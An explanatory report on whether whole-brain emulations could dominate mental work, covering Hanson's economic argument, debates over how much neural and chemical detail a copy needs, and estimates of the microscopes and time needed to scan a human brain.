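# Could whole-brain emulations ("ems") become the dominant intelligence?

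## What is an em, and why might ems take over most work?

A whole-brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of one person's brain that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects closely enough to behave as that brain would. The usual proposal is to preserve a brain, scan it in fine detail, work out from the scan what each part does, and run the model on a computer with a real or virtual body attached. Science fiction writers call this mind uploading. Nobody has built an em of a human or any other mammal, and the closest attempts so far are partial models of worms, flies and young fish.

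Two groups of people have written about ems. The first asks whether ems are possible. Its founding document is a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed later progress in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on whole-brain emulation. The second group asks what ems would do to the economy if they worked. For a long time it was little more than Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, who has argued since 1994 that ems would take over almost all jobs.

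A brain works largely through neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. One neuron acts on the next at a junction called a synapse. One cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. A map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them is called a connectome. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish with experience. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and it is how a brain learns and remembers. A model with a perfect connectome and fixed synapses might hold a short conversation, but it could not learn a new job.

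### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom take the word "emulation" from computing. A simulation can match a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their formal definition starts with a system whose internal state x(t) changes with each input I by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and whose output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if it starts in a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the states of one system are translated into the states of the other.

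An em can't be expected to match a brain's behaviour exactly. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that the smallest error in the starting state grows until the copy behaves differently from the original. But brains are noisy anyway, and people stay recognisably themselves despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an em would do something the original person might have done, though not necessarily what they actually did, and that would be enough for an employer.

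Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it. An em would recall the memory or report that it had none. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the original's neurons, and they grade models on features such as wiring, cell types and plasticity to decide which count as emulations. Fidelity to the original is measured separately, so a model can pass that test and still be a poor likeness.

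Copying a brain's causal structure matters to an employer only because the copy should handle unfamiliar cases, where imitating past outputs tends to fail. A simulation or an engineered AI (one that people build or train without copying any individual brain) would earn just as much as an em if it handled those cases equally well.

### Moving a mind without understanding it

Hanson uses a comparison with old software to explain why we might be able to copy a brain before understanding how it thinks. If a useful program runs only on an obsolete computer, one way to keep it is to study what it does and write a new program that does the same. Another, as he explained to the journalist John Horgan (*When Simulations Replace Reality*), is to write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one to the program. The program then runs unchanged, and its new owner doesn't need to know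 how it works. Engineered AI corresponds to the rewrite, and an em to the emulator. To make an em, engineers would have to learn how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, but not why billions of such cells together can draft a contract.

When Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, first made the comparison, he called the process "porting". Lee (2011), in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, pointed out that this is the wrong word, since programmers port software by modifying it, which requires understanding it in some detail. His more serious objection was that one computer can emulate another because people designed both, whereas nobody designed the brain. A computer emulator reproduces the processor and the contents of memory but ignores the currents in the wires, which works because the machine's designers kept logic and electronics apart. Hanson's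 comparison holds only if the brain has a similar dividing line. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if no such line exists.

They also argue that the builders could not be completely ignorant of how the brain works. Someone has to know which features of a scan matter and how to test the finished model, so in practice the work would require broad knowledge of the brain's low-level parts and some knowledge of the whole.

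Given a dividing line, an em requires three things:

1. a scan of a particular brain, with enough spatial and chemical detail;
2. working models of the parts that the scan shows;
3. computers powerful and cheap enough to run the result.

Hanson and the 2008 roadmap agree on this list in substance. Zanichelli and colleagues add recordings of living brains at work, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly or how fast each neuron responds. Everyone could see ems coming if cheap computers were the last piece to arrive, but Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects no warning if the cell models came last, with scanners and computers already available.

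### The economic argument

*The Age of Em* assumes that ems are cheap and uses ordinary supply and demand to work out what would follow in competitive, lightly regulated markets. The 1994 essay already contained the core of this reasoning, which proceeds in steps.

Someone might offer to pay for a copy of an em who is a good contract lawyer. The copy would have her skills immediately, without having to go through childhood or law school, and could earn a lawyer's wage. If she thinks the copy's life would be worth living at that wage, she may well agree. The copy could also pay for itself by borrowing the price of its hardware and repaying the loan from its earnings.

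The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their wage down, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest she will accept. Hanson argues that little would change even if most ems found this repugnant and refused, because a few willing ones could fill the market, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their work, and a large share of those who remain are copies of the same woman.

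How low can the wage go? In an interview with the website io9 (io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*), Hanson gave a formula in words. In symbols it is

w = h + T/n + p

where w is the wage, h the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T the cost of training an em for the job, n the number of trained copies, and p whatever extra payoff it takes to get a second good em to compete. Suppose, with invented figures, that human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that h is $10,000 a year, that training costs $1 million, which the investor wants back within the year, and that p is $1,000.

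| Copies (n) | Training cost per copy (T/n) | Lowest sustainable wage (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100,000 | $111,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $21,000 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1 | $11,001 |

With ten copies, the em costs more than the human lawyer, but with a thousand she costs about an eighth as much. Further copying would barely lower her wage, because hardware already accounts for nearly all of it. Hanson is a little more cautious about real markets. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once a thousand people have been scanned and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are known. Here that would mean at most about $40,000. But if the hardware cost, h, were $1 million a year, human lawyers would keep their jobs, because copying removes only the cost of training and the wage can never fall below h.

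In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein 2016), Hanson argues that ems are so like people that if they are better or cheaper at any job, they are probably better or cheaper at most. He is answering economists' standard reply to fears of this kind, that machines take some jobs and people move to others. Earlier machines, he says, were very unlike people, so machines and people were each better at some jobs. The economist Eli Dourado has reservations about the em scenario on behavioural grounds, but accepts in *The behavioral economics of strong AI* that where a machine can do a task, the wage is what it costs to rent the machine.

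Economic growth is limited because workers can't be produced as quickly as machines, and giving each worker more machines brings diminishing returns. In a textbook formula, output is K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. Doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26 per cent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Once factories can make both, the economy can grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves, which Hanson estimates takes a few weeks.

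Hanson supports the figure with history. In a talk titled *The Age of Em*, like his book, he says the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so a similar jump would cut the next doubling time to roughly a month. Three eras, with two jumps between them, are a weak basis for a forecast. The argument from factories is better, but it only works if mines, power stations and chip plants multiply at the same pace, and doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. The fall in wages does not depend on such fast growth, and ems could take most work even in an economy that doubled every five years.

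### The world that Hanson describes

In the resulting world, most wages go to copies of the thousand most productive originals, according to the book, or of "a few hundred" people, according to Hanson's interviews. Many copies exist only long enough to do one short task. Ems work mostly in virtual offices, which run on computer hardware in a few dense, hot cities.

Ems also think fast, typically at about 1,000 times human speed. Hanson estimates that running an em twice as fast costs about twice as much, so a given piece of work costs about the same at any speed. The choice of speed therefore depends on other considerations, mainly career length. Minds become inflexible with age, which limits a useful career to perhaps a century of experience, and a career works best if it ends before the economy changes beyond recognition. At 1,000 times human speed, an em experiences about 83 years in a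 month. This figure depends on the growth estimate. If the economy doubled once a year, the same reasoning would give about 100 times human speed.

The whole era lasts a year or two by the calendar, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson told Klein that he does not know what comes after it.

### What "dominant" means here

Ems could do nearly all the world's work while owning almost none of its wealth. Humans would start the era with all the capital, and Hanson expects their investments to double along with the economy, though people with no assets beyond their ability to work could starve unless somebody provides for them. The economist Bryan Caplan, on Econlib, restates the outcome as vast numbers of intelligent machines earning only their subsistence, alongside a small human population living well on its property. Over time, according to Hanson's book,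 the human share of wealth would shrink even as the total rose. Doing most of the work would not necessarily give ems political control either, since a population can supply most of a country's labour and have no vote.

In this report, ems are dominant if they earn most of the income paid for mental work, even if they owe it to a lender or an owner. This standard is narrower than Hanson's, which covers almost all jobs, including physical ones. It compares ems with both human workers and engineered AI. Ems could meet it even if each earned little, because trillions of small wages can add up to most of all wages.

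To hold a job, an em must function as the original person did, which includes learning, taking instructions and getting on with colleagues. The wage argument does not depend on whether the em is conscious.

### The chain of premises

Sandberg and Bostrom list the technical assumptions behind emulation, and Hanson's economics adds several more. Ems come to dominate by the route he describes only if all of them hold, so the conclusion can be no more probable than the weakest premise, and is likely to be a good deal less so. Seven independent premises with an 80 per cent chance each would give about 21 per cent. These are not independent (a brain that has to be copied in finer detail is also harder to scan and dearer to run), but the warning stands. The premises are:

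1. A computer can reproduce whatever in the brain affects behaviour, and there is a level of detail, well above single atoms, below which differences can be ignored.
2. A scanner can capture an entire human brain at that level.
3. Researchers can turn the scan into a working model, with enough of a body and its surroundings for the model to act sanely and learn.
4. The hardware to run the model costs less than the work is worth.
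5. The copied mind, which its makers can hardly edit, works willingly and well under conditions that no human worker has known.
6. Governments allow the copying, or at least fail to prevent it everywhere.
7. Engineered AI cannot do the same work as cheaply when ems arrive, or for long enough afterwards that ems have an era at all.

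## Is there a level of detail at which a brain can be copied?

The first premise requires a dividing line in the brain, and Lee doubted that there is one. The physicist Richard Jones supports that doubt with an argument from physics and cell biology in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, an essay on his blog Soft Machines. He is confident that nobody now alive will be uploaded. He also doubts, though with much less certainty, that anyone ever will be.

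### Why a phone chip is easier to copy than a brain

Jones starts with the processor in a mobile phone. No two such chips have quite the same arrangement of atoms, and no computer could simulate one atom by atom, yet engineers can predict a chip's outputs almost perfectly before the factory makes it. They can because they designed its circuits with clear thresholds, so small differences in how the atoms are arranged don't change whether a signal counts as a one or a zero.

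He thinks that a brain offers no such shortcut, for reasons that build on one another:

1. A wiring diagram is not enough. To run one, modellers need equations for each synapse, with values that differ between synapses and change over time. Unless they understand the molecules involved, they would have to measure those values synapse by synapse.
2. Evolution had no reason to keep logic and physics apart. Signals passing through a synapse alter its proteins, which changes how it handles later signals, so the information keeps remodelling the tissue.
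3. Molecules do the work at every stage. Proteins change shape in response to voltage or to other chemicals, and by doing so they open channels, release transmitters and strengthen synapses. Jones cites the biologist Dennis Bray, who pointed out that a single protein can act as a logic gate. Amoebas find food with circuits of such proteins, and neurons inherited the same machinery.
4. The basic unit of biological computing is therefore the molecule, and a true simulation of a brain has to go down to it. No foreseeable computer could do that.

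The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth does not follow from them, because a model can include the effects of molecules without tracking each one. Nobody designed the atmosphere either, yet forecasters model it as a fluid with a temperature and a pressure at each point.

Neuroscientists already do something similar with ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles in and out of a neuron. The standard equation for the voltage V across a patch of the cell's membrane is

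C dV/dt = I − Σ gᵢ(V − Eᵢ)

where C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, I is the incoming current, gᵢ is the combined conductance of all the open channels of type i, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which the current through them stops. Each channel flips open and shut at random. But if there are N of them, each open half the time, the number open typically strays from its average by a fraction of only 1/√N, which is 1 per cent for 10,000 channels and 10 per cent for 100. A modeller can treat a large patch as predictable and add a random term for a small one.

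A weaker form of Jones's claim still holds. Even if modellers don't need to follow every molecule, they need to know roughly how many of each important kind there are, where they are and what state they are in. A wiring diagram doesn't record that. Jones also objects that a map of a dead brain doesn't capture the brain's electrical state. This probably matters less, since surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients generally wake with their memories.

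### Hanson's reply

In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson called the essay generic scepticism. He argues that evolution does design things, and that its designs follow familiar engineering principles. Bodies have separate organs, cells have separate compartments, and an animal uses one main type of muscle and one main fast signalling system for many purposes. Signals can remodel brain tissue, but engineers already sell programmable chips whose circuits can also change after manufacture. He adds that if the role of molecules made brains impossible to emulate, the same would be true of bones, blood and lungs, yet engineers have built working substitutes for several organs without modelling them molecule by molecule.

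His positive argument is about signal processors in general. A device that has to turn inputs into outputs reliably will fail if heat, knocks or chemical drift leak into its signals. Any design process, evolution included, must therefore keep the signals from mixing with the device's "extra" physical properties, so only a tiny fraction of its properties carry signals. To emulate the device, one identifies the properties that do, finds out how each part maps incoming signals to outgoing ones, and reproduces those mappings accurately enough. Hanson cites the 200,000 people with artificial ears as daily proof that this works.

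The artificial ears are cochlear implants, which pick up sound with a microphone and stimulate the auditory nerve directly, doing the job of damaged sensory cells in the inner ear. Their success is evidence that one part of the nervous system has an interface simple enough to imitate without molecular detail. But the signal is much cruder than a healthy ear's, and users often need months of practice to follow speech well while their brains learn to interpret it. An em would have to replace the brain that does this learning, and no second brain would make up for its errors.

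The comparison with other organs has a similar weakness. A metal hip can replace a natural one because any joint that bears the load will do, but a contract lawyer's brain is worth copying for what distinguishes it from other brains.

A programmable chip can change its own wiring and still have a clean dividing line. But its designers chose the format in which it stores that wiring, and rewiring doesn't alter the transistors, so an engineer can copy the chip by reading out its settings and loading them into another one. A brain's settings are physical features, such as the number of receptors at a synapse, and neuroscientists don't yet have a full list of these features or of the rules by which activity changes them.

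The remaining argument, from shielding, is the best part of the reply. It gives a good reason to expect that most of a brain's physical properties are irrelevant, but it doesn't identify which ones. If brains evolved to use a hormone for signalling, for example, that hormone is relevant. The relevant properties could also be a tiny fraction of the total and still be very numerous. Jones puts the number of synapses in a human brain at between a hundred trillion and a thousand trillion. A model that recorded a hundred numbers for each synapse would ignore nearly all of its physical detail, as Hanson expects, but would still need at least ten quadrillion numbers.

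### Schulman on layers

In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, Schulman (2009) reached a conclusion close to Jones's by asking what makes a computer a computer. Schulman explains that engineers build computers in layers, and that each layer is "causally closed", meaning that one can explain everything that happens in it without mentioning the layers above or below. For example, "I clicked and the file opened" is a complete explanation, and so is a list of the transistors that switched.

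Schulman argues that nature has layers only in our descriptions of it. A chemist can set physics aside for convenience, but a complete account of a chemical reaction has to include it. In the brain, thoughts and tissue change each other, which Schulman calls a "tangled hierarchy". A copy must therefore include every level that affects the mind and is affected by it. Neurons also have no ready-made specification, so researchers have to infer one from observation and can never be certain that it is complete.

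This is an argument against copying a mind at a high level, say as a list of beliefs and habits, but a much weaker one against copying it at a low level. Thoughts change the brain through neurons and molecules, so a model that contains the right neurons and molecules also contains the tangle. Schulman more or less accepts this. He grants that duplicating a mind at a very low level may be possible, but objects that its makers would then have no idea how to control or improve it. That is more a problem for the fifth premise (that the copy works willingly and well) than for the first. In a follow-up for The New Atlantis, he called the matter an open question and listed what someone emulating a brain would need to know, including which of its physical properties they could safely leave out.

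### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum concludes that a connectome alone would almost certainly not be enough to reproduce a mind.

His main evidence is neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how neurons respond. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence an entire circuit. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose nervous system has only about 300 neurons, they affect every neuron and synapse. Hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs also affect behaviour, and they don't appear in a connectome either. Drugs are the plainest example, since a pill can make someone calm, excited or sleepy within the hour, probably without altering the connectome.

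Mandelbaum argues that this leaves believers in emulation with two options. They can hold that the mind depends on what its parts do, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons, perhaps much smaller. Emulation would then need far more information than its advocates had hoped, and if it required copying every molecule, it would be infeasible for a very long time. Or they can accept a biological theory of consciousness, in which experience depends on the particular machinery of living brains. An em might then feel nothing, and since wanting seems to involve feeling, it might also have no desires and perhaps no beliefs. Its owners would have a machine that could calculate, but they would not know how to motivate it.

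The second possibility threatens the economic argument less than it seems to. If a lawyer's feelings affect what she does, they must affect which of her neurons fire, and a model that omits this effect will behave wrongly in ways that testers can detect. If her feelings don't affect what she does, an em of her will draft the same contracts without them.

On the first option, Mandelbaum moves too quickly from "smaller than a neuron" to "every molecule". A model can represent a hormone by its concentration in the blood. For a neuromodulator, the model needs its concentration in different parts of the brain and some record of which neurons have receptors for it. That is far less detail than a copy of every molecule, though it is still a lot to measure. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the brains they review use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, and that researchers have sensors for only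 a small fraction of them. Hanson says that most people who expect ems also expect to need scans with a lot of chemical detail, so Mandelbaum has refuted a cruder proposal than theirs.

### One rhythm from many settings

Some of the best evidence on how precise a copy must be comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. It contains a circuit called the pyloric network, which produces a steady rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit, each with its own combination of synapse strengths and cell properties. Widely different combinations could produce virtually indistinguishable rhythms.

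The result suggests that a builder need not get every value exactly right, because an error in one place can offset an error in another. But the result came from models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned in *Models Wagging the Dog* whether a database of models can establish how real circuits are built. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) did experiments and reported in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* that synapses can compensate for differences in how excitable the cells are.

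The same line of research also raises a problem for copying an individual, because circuits that produce the same rhythm under normal conditions can respond very differently when disturbed. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how extreme temperatures make the pyloric rhythm "crash" in different ways in different animals. If engineers adjusted an em until it matched its original's behaviour on ordinary days, they might settle on quite different internal values and find out only when something unusual happened, which is when an em is supposed to do better than an imitation.

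It also matters which values are wrong. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built a hundred models of the circuit that behaved alike, with seven synapses and nine kinds of current, and found that the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels. An ordinary connectome shows the synapses but almost nothing about the channels, so at least in this circuit, it would omit the information that matters more for the rhythm.

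The crab circuit also provides a test of Hanson's claim that only a few properties matter. *Optimization and variability can coexist* examines a version with twenty adjustable values, each setting the number of one type of channel. Near a setting that works well, the performance lost through small errors is roughly

loss ≈ ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ₂₀c₂₀²)

where each c is the error in one particular combination of the twenty values and λ is the circuit's sensitivity to that combination. If Hanson's picture were exactly right, a few of the λs would be large and the rest close to zero. In fact they are spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale. Some combinations matter far more than others, as he says, but there is no gap at which to separate the key properties from the extra ones. If each λ is a tenth of the one before, a builder can afford an error about three times as large in each successive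 combination, and how many combinations need measuring depends on how good the copy has to be.

The same paper describes how neurons keep their behaviour stable by adjusting the number of channels they make in response to their own electrical activity. An em with a working model of this feedback might correct some of its builders' mistakes by itself. Without it, small errors could grow as the em learned and aged.

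### The candidate levels

Dendrites and glia also complicate the choice. Dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, do some computing themselves. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can set off a local electrical spike, while the same inputs scattered over the whole cell may not, so a model that treats the neuron as a single point will sometimes get its output wrong. Modellers deal with this by dividing each neuron into compartments with separate voltages. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, clear transmitters from synapses and regulate the chemicals around neurons. Nobody knows how much of this glial activity an em would need, but much of it is slow, and a model might be able to represent it with averages.

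| Level of detail | What the model includes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring only | Which neurons connect to which | Too coarse: drugs and hormones change behaviour without changing the wiring |
| Point neurons | Wiring, synapse strengths and cell types, with one voltage per neuron | Reproduces some circuits, but misses computing within dendrites |
| Compartments | Several voltages per neuron, and the channels in each part | Captures dendrites and the channels to which the crab rhythm is sensitive |
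| Compartments with chemistry | The above, plus neuromodulators, hormones, glia and the molecules that change synapses | Covers every mechanism discussed here, using amounts and concentrations |
| Individual molecules | The position and state of each relevant molecule | Jones's level; none of the findings above requires it |

The fourth level looks most likely, perhaps with less detail in brain regions where that turns out to be enough. Each step down the table makes the scan harder and the em more expensive to run.

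### Why randomness is not an obstacle

Jones stresses that randomness pervades molecular computing, because water molecules constantly jostle the proteins that do the computing. He also explains that a computer can imitate this with a random number generator. An em only has to behave in a way its original might have.

Noise in the brain may make it easier to emulate. When Schulman asked how much detail an emulation needs, a physicist replied in the comments that neurons are too noisy for exact biological correctness to matter. Schulman answered that small errors might instead add up to wild differences in behaviour, as they do when a computer's processor regularly malfunctions. Whether errors add up depends on whether they are random or systematic. If a neuron sums 10,000 equal inputs and each is wrong by a random 10 per cent, the errors largely cancel and the total is off by about 0.1 per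 cent. If every input is 10 per cent too strong, the total is also 10 per cent too high, because averaging doesn't remove an error that all the inputs share. An em can therefore tolerate a good deal of random error in the scan, but much less systematic error in the models of its parts.

Molecular noise and the replacement of proteins also limit how fine the necessary detail can be. Most proteins in a synapse last for days or weeks before the cell replaces them, but a lawyer remembers her training for decades. Whatever stores that memory must survive both the noise and the replacement, so it can't depend on the exact position of any one molecule.

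Jones very tentatively offers a more exotic argument. He traces the randomness to quantum fluctuations in the forces between molecules, and connects this with computer scientist Scott Aaronson's speculation that some quantum events are unpredictable in a deeper sense than ordinary chance. If both ideas are right, Jones suggests, uploading may be impossible in principle. But it would follow only that nobody can predict exactly what a given person will do, and an em doesn't require such a prediction.

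### What would settle it

Zanichelli and colleagues say that which details are necessary is "a strictly empirical question" and propose to answer it in small animals first. Researchers would record the activity of a worm, fly or young fish, then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. They could build a series of increasingly detailed models from these data and see when further detail stops improving the predictions.

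The crab experiments suggest that matching a species' normal behaviour is too easy a test, because many wrong models will do it, though existing worm and fly models reproduce only some of that behaviour. In a good test, researchers would disturb an animal with heat, drugs or silenced neurons and check whether the model responds as that individual did, not just as its species does. To test memory, they could train mice on different tasks, scan their brains, and check whether a model built from each scan performs that mouse's task without further training.

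If models with compartments and chemistry passed such tests in mice, Jones's fourth step would be wrong for practical purposes, although the result might not carry over to human brains. If predictions kept improving as models added detail, down to the states of individual molecules, he would be right, and a human em would be beyond any scanner or computer now in prospect.

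## Can a whole human brain be scanned?

A model with compartments and chemistry needs a scan that shows every synapse in the brain and, as far as possible, which channels and receptors each neuron carries. Laboratories can already image the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, and some of the chemistry of much smaller pieces. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no physical limit to scanning all of it, but with today's methods this would take far more microscopes and labour than any scientific project has ever had.

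### Why the brain has to be dead

The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so a scanner has to divide the brain into cubes, called voxels, 10 to 20 nanometres across. Functional MRI, the usual way to watch activity in a living person's brain, has voxels of a millimetre or more. One such voxel contains as much tissue as the largest piece of human brain yet imaged at synaptic resolution.

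Other methods have different limits. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes cannot distinguish individual cells below a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Electrodes can pick out single neurons, but only a few thousand at a time out of 86 billion. X-rays penetrate further, but the doses needed to see synapses damage even dead tissue. Researchers who imaged synapses this way had to cool their samples and embed them in radiation-resistant resin. The person being emulated must therefore die before the scan, from illness or by arrangement.

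### From a brain to a wiring diagram

The first step is to fix the brain with chemicals such as formaldehyde, which bond its proteins to one another and halt decay. Technicians pump the chemicals through the blood vessels as the animal dies. The cutting and imaging can then take years, but the fixing has to be quick because a brain without oxygen soon deteriorates. A laboratory can choose when a mouse dies, but for a person, a team would have to wait at the bedside or the death would have to be planned. Nobody has yet shown that fixing preserves every molecule an em would need.

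The next step depends on the microscope. For electron microscopy, which sends a beam of electrons at or through the tissue, a machine cuts the brain into slices 30 to 40 nanometres thick, or shaves the surface away layer by layer between images. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that one cubic millimetre of mouse brain was cut into 28,000 slices. Some slices tear, fold or get lost, and each gap interrupts the tracing of every fibre that crosses it.

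Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue before imaging it. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water, and the proteins move apart with it. After 16-fold swelling, two points 20 nanometres apart are 320 nanometres apart, which an ordinary light microscope can resolve. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024), a human brain swollen 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long. Technicians would therefore have to cut it up before or after swelling, and no one has a reliable way of doing either. The gel can also stretch unevenly, so that the pieces no longer fit together exactly.

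The two methods differ most in the chemistry they reveal. Electron microscopes show membranes and synapses very clearly but can't distinguish one kind of receptor or channel from another. Expansion microscopy can identify chosen proteins by attaching fluorescent antibodies to them in the swollen tissue. One team has located more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain by staining and imaging it repeatedly. The crab experiments suggest that channels matter more than synapses, at least in that circuit, so expansion microscopy seems better suited to making an em. But 20 proteins may be too few, and each round of staining requires imaging the whole brain again.

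Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from one to the next. The tracing has to be extremely reliable. If the slices are 20 nanometres thick, a millimetre of nerve fibre crosses 50,000 images. Software that follows the fibre correctly from one image to the next 99.999 per cent of the time has a 0.99999^50,000, or about 61 per cent, chance of tracing that millimetre without a mistake. On a fibre 10 centimetres long, it would make about 50 mistakes.

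People proofread the result by hand, correcting places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* gives an estimate of 33 years of combined work by professionals and volunteers to proofread the brain of one female fly, or about half an hour per neuron. In a mouse, proofreading the local branches of a single large neuron in the cortex can take 40 hours.

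### What researchers have scanned by late 2026

Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain in enough detail to trace its wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to do it. Expansion microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains in about a day per colour, at a resolution good enough to follow a few labelled neurons but much too coarse to map the brain's wiring.

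| Animal | Largest scan at synaptic resolution | Share of the brain | Tracing and proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | All | Complete for about ten animals |
| Fruit fly | Whole female brain, 140,000 neurons; whole male brain and nerve cord, 166,000 | All | Complete |
| Young zebrafish | Whole brain, several times | All | Under way |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 120,000 neurons | 0.2 per cent | About 1,700 neurons proofread by January 2025 |
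| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 16,000 neurons | Less than a millionth | 104 neurons proofread at release |

The male fly's brain is the most recently mapped. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. Imaging was a small part of the project, which took about four years according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* and about ten according to the Russian report *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (2026). The zebrafish connectome was still unfinished in September 2026, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, a Portuguese-language article on the same fly map.

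The human sample came from a patient who had epilepsy surgery. One microscope with 61 electron beams took 326 days to image it and produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data.

The next target is 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2 per cent of the whole. Progress depends on a few specialised laboratories, though that may change. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) profiles Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. He now wants to make the technology available across biology.

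### From a mouse to a person

The projection for the mouse is easy to reproduce. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels that are each 10 nanometres across. The best microscopes, which have 91 beams, average about 200 million voxels per second, including stoppages. At that rate, one microscope would need 2.5 billion seconds, or about 80 years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so one microscope would need about 190,000 years. Finishing in a decade would require 19,000 microscopes running day and night.

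This figure is at the low end of the estimates. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 microscope-years. Collins and colleagues calculate about 330,000 microscope-years for the fastest design in their comparison, assuming that it never stops. If it runs 65 per cent of the time, as its builders expect, the total is closer to 500,000. At the speed of the 61-beam machine that scanned the human sample, the total is over a million.

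Scanning time is harder to project for expansion microscopy. The most complete demonstration so far, a method called LICONN, imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years, but LICONN used a standard laboratory microscope that was not built for speed. An instrument called ExA-SPIM records voxels 56 times as quickly, but the scanning time can't simply be divided by 56, because ExA-SPIM's voxels are much bigger. Collins and colleagues calculate that even after 24-fold swelling, each voxel would cover about 42 × 42 × 104 nanometres of the original tissue, which they consider too coarse for tracing. Reaching the 13 nanometres they think tracing requires would take nearly 80-fold swelling, and each doubling of the swelling multiplies the volume to image by eight.

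They do find one combination that could be much faster. A type of light-sheet microscope, which illuminates a thin layer of tissue at a time, might scan a human brain in about 11,000 microscope-years if 4.5-fold swelling were enough. So far its builders have tried it only with 2-fold swelling, which did not show all the synapses. Huffman also belonged to the team at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops expansion methods, so his paper is not a disinterested comparison, although its arithmetic is correct.

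| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel size in the original tissue | About 4 × 4 × 33 nm | About 10 × 10 × 26 nm (LICONN) |
| Microscope-years for a human brain at speeds already achieved | About 1 million | About 900,000 |
| Microscope-years at projected speeds | 190,000 to 500,000 | 11,000 to 545,000 |
| Price of one microscope | $250,000 to $10 million | $100,000 to $300,000 (light-sheet) |
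| Molecules shown | Very few | 20 or more proteins |
| Whole brains mapped | Worm, fly | None |

Scanning a human brain in ten years would take 19,000 multi-beam electron microscopes at $4 million each, which would cost $76 billion before maintenance and staff. The fastest light-sheet combination would need about 1,100 microscopes at $300,000 each, or about $340 million, but this depends on a method that nobody has yet made to work.

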